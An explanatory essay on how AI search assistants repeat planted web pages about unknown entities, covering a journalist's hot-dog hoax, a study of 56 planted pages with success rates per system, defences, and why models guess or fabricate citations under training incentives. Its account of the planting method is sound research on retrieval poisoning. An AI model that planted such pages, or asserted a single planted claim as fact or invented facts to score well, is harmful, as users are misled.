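In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent about 20 minutes writing a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website. He ranked himself first, claiming he had eaten seven and a half hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Some of the other journalists on the list were real and had given him permission, and he made up the rest.

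Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's tools were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini reproduced his text almost word for word in its own app and in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Google's records showed no previous public interest in the topic, so his page had no competition.

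This case almost certainly involved retrieval, because a day is far too short for a developer to train and release a model. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* also attributes it to chatbots searching the live web instead of answering from memory.

Germain is a real journalist with a public record, so only the contest was entirely new. He also invented some traffic police officers, as fictional as Ilse Varnholt, and published a page about their skill at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview described a Miami officer who directed traffic while spinning three hoops.

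Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the hot-dog claim. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) credits it with resisting, while Gizmodo says it may only have been slower to find the page. Claude could have answered without searching, searched and missed the page, or read the page and doubted it. Only the last of these would be source vigilance, and one trial isn't enough to determine which happened.

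The answers changed after the BBC published Germain's story. Gizmodo found that Google's summary now stated that no prominent technology journalist was known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical ranking of four famous technology reporters. When asked for real information, it attributed Germain's title to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to his page.

Coverage that debunks a claim also puts more copies of it online. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* later published a page that gave her the title, but at least one chatbot kept naming Germain. He thinks this was mainly because so many pages mentioned him by then, including the BBC article, which said the story was false. This is one anecdote with other possible explanations, but it suggests that chatbots are less likely to repeat a later false claim once other pages cover the same subject.

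Companies have more serious reasons to plant false facts. Germain found AI answers that falsely described a brand of cannabis gummies as free from side effects.

### Fifty-six planted pages

Guerra and colleagues measured how often planting false facts works. They invented 56 claims in business, health, law, politics and technology, checked that ChatGPT's search found little about each, and published one web page per claim. The claims were of five types: newly coined terms, new meanings for old words, new names for familiar ideas, rumours about real recent events, such as that all small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red, and conspiracies. The researchers kept the claims as harmless as they could and took the pages down afterwards.

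The researchers asked three search-equipped systems about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. Of the 504 responses, 31.0% included planted content in some form: 28.6% cited the page, 1.0% used its content without a link, and 1.4% only listed the link.

The site that hosted a page made the largest difference. Fifteen pages were on new sites that the researchers left for search engines to discover unaided, and none of these pages appeared in a response. Excluding them, the success rate rises to 42.3%.

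| System | Page on an established site | Page on a new site indexed by Google | Page on a new site left undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |

Guerra and colleagues conclude that the choice of system had no large effect, and the overall rates were almost equal, at 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the others. This similarity seems partly coincidental, since the table shows that Gemini included planted content twice as often as ChatGPT on the established site but only a third as often on the newer sites. The statistical model estimated one effect per system across all sites, so these differences largely cancelled out. To use them when choosing a system, a user would need to know in advance where a deceiver had published.

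Asking sceptically did little to keep planted content out of responses. It appeared in 28% of responses to sceptical questions, 31% to neutral ones and 34% to excited ones. The results rule out tone doubling or halving the odds of planted content appearing, but not a smaller effect.

Asking sceptically had more effect on whether responses included a warning. Of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page, 26.8% included one, for example that nobody had confirmed the claim. The share was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones. Overall, 25% of neutral questions and 15% of sceptical ones led to planted content without a warning. Asking sceptically is therefore worthwhile, but it gives only weak protection.

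These figures count citations, so a response that linked to the page but added that no other source supported it would still count as a success for the attacker. Even a citation without a warning may do no harm. One page accurately described the real practice of logging in with two proofs of identity, but gave it the invented name "dual-proof login". The page that coins a term is also a reasonable place to look for its meaning. The share of responses that stated a falsehood as fact must therefore be smaller than 31%, although the study doesn't report it. The attack might have succeeded more often if several pages had appeared to confirm each claim, rather than just one page making it.

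Rumours about recent events succeeded most often and conspiracies least. On the established site, all nine responses about green jackets as political branding at an AI summit in New Delhi cited the planted page, while none of the nine about governments using 5G masts to move people to the countryside did. This may be because models have stored a good deal about 5G conspiracy theories and nothing about jackets at a particular summit. Guerra and colleagues suggest that loaded questions may trigger safeguards. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

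Chatbots drew on a page more often when the question used more of the page's vocabulary. ChatGPT's rate rose from 29% to 39%. A chatbot is therefore more likely to repeat a false story to someone who has already heard most of it.

### When searching helps

Search can also protect against invented names, as it often does for concepts like those in PhantomBench. Before publishing their pages, Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT, with search available, neutral questions about 23 of their claims. ChatGPT denied 17 and related the other six to real concepts, adding unsupported statements in three cases.

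This result is encouraging, but it's weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had kept most of their claims because ChatGPT searched and reported finding little, so a high denial rate isn't surprising. They also didn't ask the same questions without search, so the result doesn't show how much the search contributed.

Whether search helps or harms should depend on where the unfamiliar name came from. Suppose half of the unfamiliar names that users ask about belong to real things, and 95% of those real things have a web page. Let q be the share of invented names for which somebody has planted a page. The probability that a thing is real is then

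if the search finds a page: 0.95 / (0.95 + q)

if the search finds nothing: 0.05 / (0.05 + 1 − q)

| Share of invented names with a planted page (q) | Probability it is real, page found | Probability it is real, nothing found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 5% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |

The starting figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Misspellings, trick questions and names that another model made up rarely have a page about them, so q is low and a search nearly settles the matter. But whoever spreads a name through an advert or an online forum has a reason to publish a page about it too. With q at 90%, finding a page gives the model almost no information, and it has to judge the page by its author and evidence.

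Finding nothing in a search is also weaker evidence of fabrication for a private person than for a product, because many real people have no web page. If a search for Ilse Varnholt finds nothing, she may be an organ repairer without a website, but finding nothing about a supplement supposedly sold worldwide would be much more suspicious.

### Defences

Search companies can act against the pages themselves. In May 2026 Google amended its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results, though it calls the change a clarification of existing rules. Gizmodo reports that offending sites can fall in the rankings or disappear from them. This should help against mass-produced promotional pages, but a lone page in a data void may look ordinary. Guerra and colleagues make the same point about automatic defences that filter out suspicious documents or compare independent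 sources, because their pages contained no hidden instructions to detect and there were few independent sources to compare.

Requiring a second independent source would block many planted claims, but it would also suppress true ones. A real organ repairer in Tromsø might have one website and no press coverage, and a new medical finding starts out in one paper. Guerra and colleagues therefore prefer showing users how little support a claim has to removing it. They also cite research suggesting that people stop paying attention to generic warnings, so a notice on every answer about a little-known subject would probably achieve little.

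Accurate pages can supply the missing information about an unfamiliar name, as they did for bixonimania and the hot-dog contest. In each case the person behind the hoax wanted the truth to come out, and a major publication reported it. A company that invents an award for its own product doesn't want the truth to come out, and the product may be too obscure for anyone else to investigate.

Correcting a false claim on the web helps less once a model has learned it. The developer can retrain the model on corrected text or give it a search tool, though the correction may not rank above remaining copies of the false claim.

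## Honest answers about unfamiliar entities

A model that has only one text about Ilse Varnholt can repeat a falsehood about her without being at fault. It can also mislead someone with a true sentence if they assume there is more evidence for it than there is. An honest answer has to be accurate about both the claim and the evidence for it.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose a model has read a page stating that Ilse repairs organs in Tromsø, and a user asks where she works. The model could give any of these answers:

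- Assertion: "She works in Tromsø."
- Attribution: "According to the page, she works in Tromsø."
- Hedging: "She probably works in Tromsø."
- Abstention: "I don't know where she works."

A model can state a fact without a caveat when the user already knows where it came from. If someone writes that their aunt Ilse repairs organs in Tromsø and asks for help with a birthday card, the model can just mention Tromsø. But if the same user asks the model to confirm that she works there, the model should explain that it has only the user's word.

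Fiction works in much the same way. If Ilse is a character in a novel, "She works in Tromsø" is true in the story, and readers discussing the novel will understand it that way. Askell and Carlsmith make this point about tarot in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its models to behave. A model can explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear. The sentence about Ilse would mislead if the model copied it from the novel into a list of real organ repairers.

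When a model's only source is a web page that the user hasn't seen, stating a claim as fact hides how little support it has. Attribution is better but can also mislead. "Sources report that she works in Tromsø" suggests several sources, and "according to her website" suggests that the page's author has been confirmed. Askell and Carlsmith count technically true statements as deceptive if they are intended to create a false impression. A more useful answer would be that the model found one page, apparently an advert for her business, which gives Tromsø as her workplace.

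Hedging is accurate when there is a reason for doubt, such as when the page is eight years old, but the word "probably" doesn't give the reason. The user can't tell whether the hedge comes from doubt about the page, a partial memory of Ilse from training or a guess based on her surname, and each would call for a different check. If a model hedges every answer, its hedges also don't help the user distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones.

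A model should abstain when asked for Ilse's birthplace, which the page doesn't mention, but abstaining about her workplace is misleading because the model has relevant information. A model also has little basis for saying that a private person doesn't exist, which is very different from saying it has no information about her.

### Lies, confabulations and honest mistakes

Suppose Ilse works in Bergen and the model answers "Tromsø". If a page gave the wrong town and nothing about it looked suspicious, the model repeated a falsehood in good faith. If no text mentioned her and the model made up the town, it confabulated. It lied only if it had the right town and gave the wrong one to mislead the user.

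The answer is the same in all three cases, so its wording can't distinguish them. Removing the page separates the first two fairly well, because if the model then declines or names a different town, the page was probably the source. Showing that the model lied is much harder, because it requires evidence about what the model represents as true and what its answer is meant to achieve. Gemini 3.6 Flash explained many invented terms that it rejected when asked directly whether they existed. That is worse than simple ignorance, but it doesn't show an aim to deceive, since the wording of the question may have triggered a different response pattern.

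A model that repeats an impossible statistic from a seller's leaflet hasn't lied, but it has failed to scrutinize its source. Training a model to admit ignorance should reduce confabulation, but it should do little to stop the model from repeating claims from a false page that shows no sign of being wrong.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because their training and tests reward guessing.

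It begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A model that produced only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, by checking which it considers more probable. Sorting is impossible when the data contains no pattern to learn. Nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday, for example, so a model that hasn't seen the date can't separate it from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

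err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_sort is the share of statements it missorts in an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is small for birthdays. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the data, and pretraining tends to keep it small.

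For arbitrary facts like birthdays, this implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is a standard estimate, due to Alan Turing, of how likely the next fact is to be completely new, as Ilse's birthday would be.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing a birthday at random therefore scores better on average than declining, even though the guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

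Suppose two models each know 60 of the answers on a 100-question test. One declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 of them right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite making 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know".

A penalty for errors changes the ranking. If each wrong answer costs L points, a guess is worth

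p − (1 − p) · L

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, 3 above 75%, and 9 above 90%. With a penalty of 1, the cautious model still scores 60, but the guesser drops to 28.

A similar reversal occurs with real models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly every question and got over three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet its accuracy was slightly lower.

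### How much the incentive explains

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much confabulation comes from the incentive. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that very little does. They say a transformer only continues patterns and has no internal representation of what it doesn't know, so rewarding abstention gives it no way to decide when to abstain.

This is hard to reconcile with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that strengthening Gemma 2's features for unknown names raised refusals and removing them lowered refusals. Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that refusal is a learned pattern, and half-familiar names show how it can fail. They propose an external checker that compares each claim with a structured database and blocks any that don't fit. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. But no database lists Ilse, so the checker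 would presumably block true statements about her too.

Another objection is that no training can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Both claims can be true if "I don't know" is a failure to match the truth under the proof's definition, as it seems to be. Neither claim establishes how often a model will invent facts such as a birthplace.

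*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones. Wei Xing, in an essay on ScienceAlert, writes that users also want confident answers, and that estimating confidence takes extra computation. If so, fixing the benchmarks would remove only part of the pressure to answer confidently.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the incentive explanation with 900 questions on law, science and medicine, including some about works that don't exist. Across 12 versions of open models, post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations made post-trained models fabricate far more and base models slightly less, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects.

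This looks like good evidence for the incentive explanation, but Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it didn't. The results could also arise because post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model asked for citations supplies some. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training.

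*TruthRL* (2025) did change the reward, though for ordinary questions rather than citations. Abstention quickly fell to nearly zero when declining scored the same as a wrong answer, but the model kept abstaining at a meaningful rate when declining scored between a right and a wrong answer. So rewards can produce the guessing habit. Outsiders can't see how developers reward commercial models, so it is still unknown how much of the guessing in those models comes from rewards.

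### What developers ask for

According to Anthropic's document, a Claude model should acknowledge when it is uncertain or lacks knowledge, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Askell and Carlsmith also criticise deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy, so hedging isn't automatically safe. They acknowledge that training is difficult and that the models may not always behave as described.

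OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to Kalai and colleagues (2026), the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They rightly call this ranking vague, since it is consistent with any penalty above zero for wrong answers and so could justify guessing at 10% confidence or declining to answer at 90%.

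Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to use good judgement about documents and search results. It can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. It should also treat instructions in a document as information, not as commands. OpenAI has asked for something similar since its first Model Spec in 2024, which classed attachments and tool outputs as untrusted data by default, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

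The rule about instructions is clearer than the more general request for scepticism, but it doesn't help with planted facts. A page claiming that Tomas Beckrell won a national honey prize contains no instructions, so a model can follow the rule and still repeat the claim. Only the request for scepticism applies, and it doesn't specify how much scepticism a single page deserves.

### Training a model to decline

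Training can make models abstain more. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded Qwen3-8B equally for correct answers and for expressing uncertainty. The original model rarely declined to answer. After training, it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The share of all PopQA questions it got wrong therefore fell from roughly three-quarters to about 27%. Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, so the model gave up far fewer correct answers than wrong ones.

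How often a model refuses questions it should answer depends heavily on the reward. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model that received no penalty for declining answerable questions became the best at refusing unanswerable ones, but it also refused many more questions that it should have answered. Adding a penalty reduced these false refusals. The stronger of two penalties worked better and still left the model good at handling unanswerable questions.

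A common scoring scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold for answering at 50% confidence, however hard the questions are. *KARL* (2026) describes how training on these scores can fail. Training samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the samples contain only errors and refusals, the refusals are reinforced, so the model may start declining almost everything early in training. Once every sampled answer is a refusal, they all get the same score and the model stops learning.

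Newer methods adjust the reward for declining to answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search the web. It first estimates how likely the model is to answer each question correctly, then rewards declining more when that probability is low. It also lowers the reward if the model declines too often and raises it if the model declines too rarely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining can reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

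These studies mostly count refusals on ordinary questions, but I would expect unnecessary refusals to occur mainly on questions about obscure real people. Jung and Gonen found that models abstain on rare real concepts about as often as on invented ones. A model that learns to decline questions about Ilse may therefore also decline to say where a real local politician was born, even when it could have recalled the answer.

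Methods that improve answers without adding information help less with unfamiliar entities. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucination. The methods for reducing it worked far better on errors that rephrasing the question could fix than on confabulations, which were the hardest to correct even with external knowledge. For Ilse's birthplace, the useful options are to decline to answer or to find a source.

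### Penalising errors

Kalai and colleagues tested whether a different scoring system would favour a more cautious model. They gave four models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a check in which the model answered each question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. Each pair of numbers below gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy only | Errors cost 1 point, model not told | Errors cost 1 point, model told |
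|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score when errors were penalized, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Telling the models about the penalty also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models were still badly overconfident. When the prompt set a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question.

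This is good evidence that the choice of score can determine whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. It doesn't show that developers will adopt such scores, although Anthropic already reports a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that is cautious only when the prompt mentions a penalty would still make things up in normal use.

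The check should work better for some facts about Ilse than for others. Two invented birthdays will rarely match, so the model would usually decline to answer. But if asked for her country, it could easily guess Norway both times and would then give that guess as its answer.

### Searching before answering

Search changes the problem more than scoring does because it can supply the missing fact. It often exposes an invented name, but it can also return a planted page. Kalai and colleagues note that even with search, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards a guess whenever the search finds no clear answer. Naboulsi cites a study of commercial legal research tools that fabricated 17–33% of the time despite having access to a case-law database.

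### Models that recall almost nothing

A more drastic remedy is to stop a model from storing facts about named entities at all. *Knowledgeless Language Models*, published in July 2026, did this by replacing names in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each placeholder stays the same within a document, so the model can learn to follow a person through a text without learning anything about that person. When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the prompt in the same way and restores them in the answer, so in effect every person is as unfamiliar to the model as Ilse Varnholt.

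The researchers trained pairs of small models, with up to 3 billion weights, on the original and the masked text. In the pair trained on the most text, 20 billion tokens, the ordinary model answered 33.8% of one set of factual questions correctly without any documents, and the knowledgeless model answered 3.7%. The knowledgeless models did better when given Wikipedia passages to read. In a pair trained on 10 billion tokens, the knowledgeless model scored 44.9 on one set of questions, compared with 35.7 for the ordinary model, and its abstention rate was 19%, compared with 11%. When the models could choose whether to search, the rate of answers unsupported by the evidence on the same set was 13.2% for the knowledgeless model and 21.5% for the ordinary one.

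Masking names should also stop a model from guessing that Ilse is German because of her surname, though pronouns still reveal gender. But the software doesn't link different names for the same person. "Ilse Varnholt" and "Ms Varnholt" could get different placeholders, and the model would then have to work out that the facts about both belong together.

The method isn't ready to replace ordinary training. The researchers fine-tuned the models separately for each task, and the largest training set was tiny by commercial standards. Applying the method to a model already trained on ordinary text lowered its accuracy without documents by only 5.6 percentage points, from 34.1% to 28.5%, so developers would probably have to train a new one from scratch. A knowledgeless model is also little use for simple factual questions when search is unavailable.

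### Fewer inventions, more deception?

A model that relies entirely on its context should confabulate less, because it has few stored associations to turn into a plausible answer. If the documents don't mention a person's birthplace, little in the weights suggests one. But the lack of stored facts should also make the model easier to deceive. If a page gives London as the capital of Poland, an ordinary model has some chance of rejecting the claim. A model without stored facts has no basis for doing so, because it treats both names as placeholders.

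The trade-off is much smaller for Ilse. An ordinary model has no stored facts about her either, so removing recall doesn't directly weaken its protection against a false claim about where she works. It does remove some indirect protection, because a model that knows nothing about Tromsø can't tell that a page is wrong when it says palm groves surround her workshop there. A knowledgeless model can still learn how organs work, since "organ" isn't a name, and could use that to doubt a leaflet claiming that hers never need tuning.

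None of these studies measures both effects properly. *Knowledgeless Language Models* comes closest, with a test that added irrelevant or misleading sentences to the evidence. The ordinary model's score fell from 91.2 to 78.5 and the knowledgeless model's from 92.0 to 82.6, so the knowledgeless model was, if anything, harder to mislead. But the test combined harmless distractions with false claims and kept the genuine evidence, so it doesn't show what happens when the only document is false, which is the usual situation with a planted page.

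A better experiment would ask both kinds of model the same questions about real and invented people, first with no document, then with an accurate one, and then with an entirely false one. Made-up answers without a document would measure confabulation, and false answers with the false document would measure how easily each model is deceived. If the reasoning here is right, the knowledgeless model should make up less about everyone. It should also accept more falsehoods than the ordinary model, but only about people the ordinary model learned about in training.
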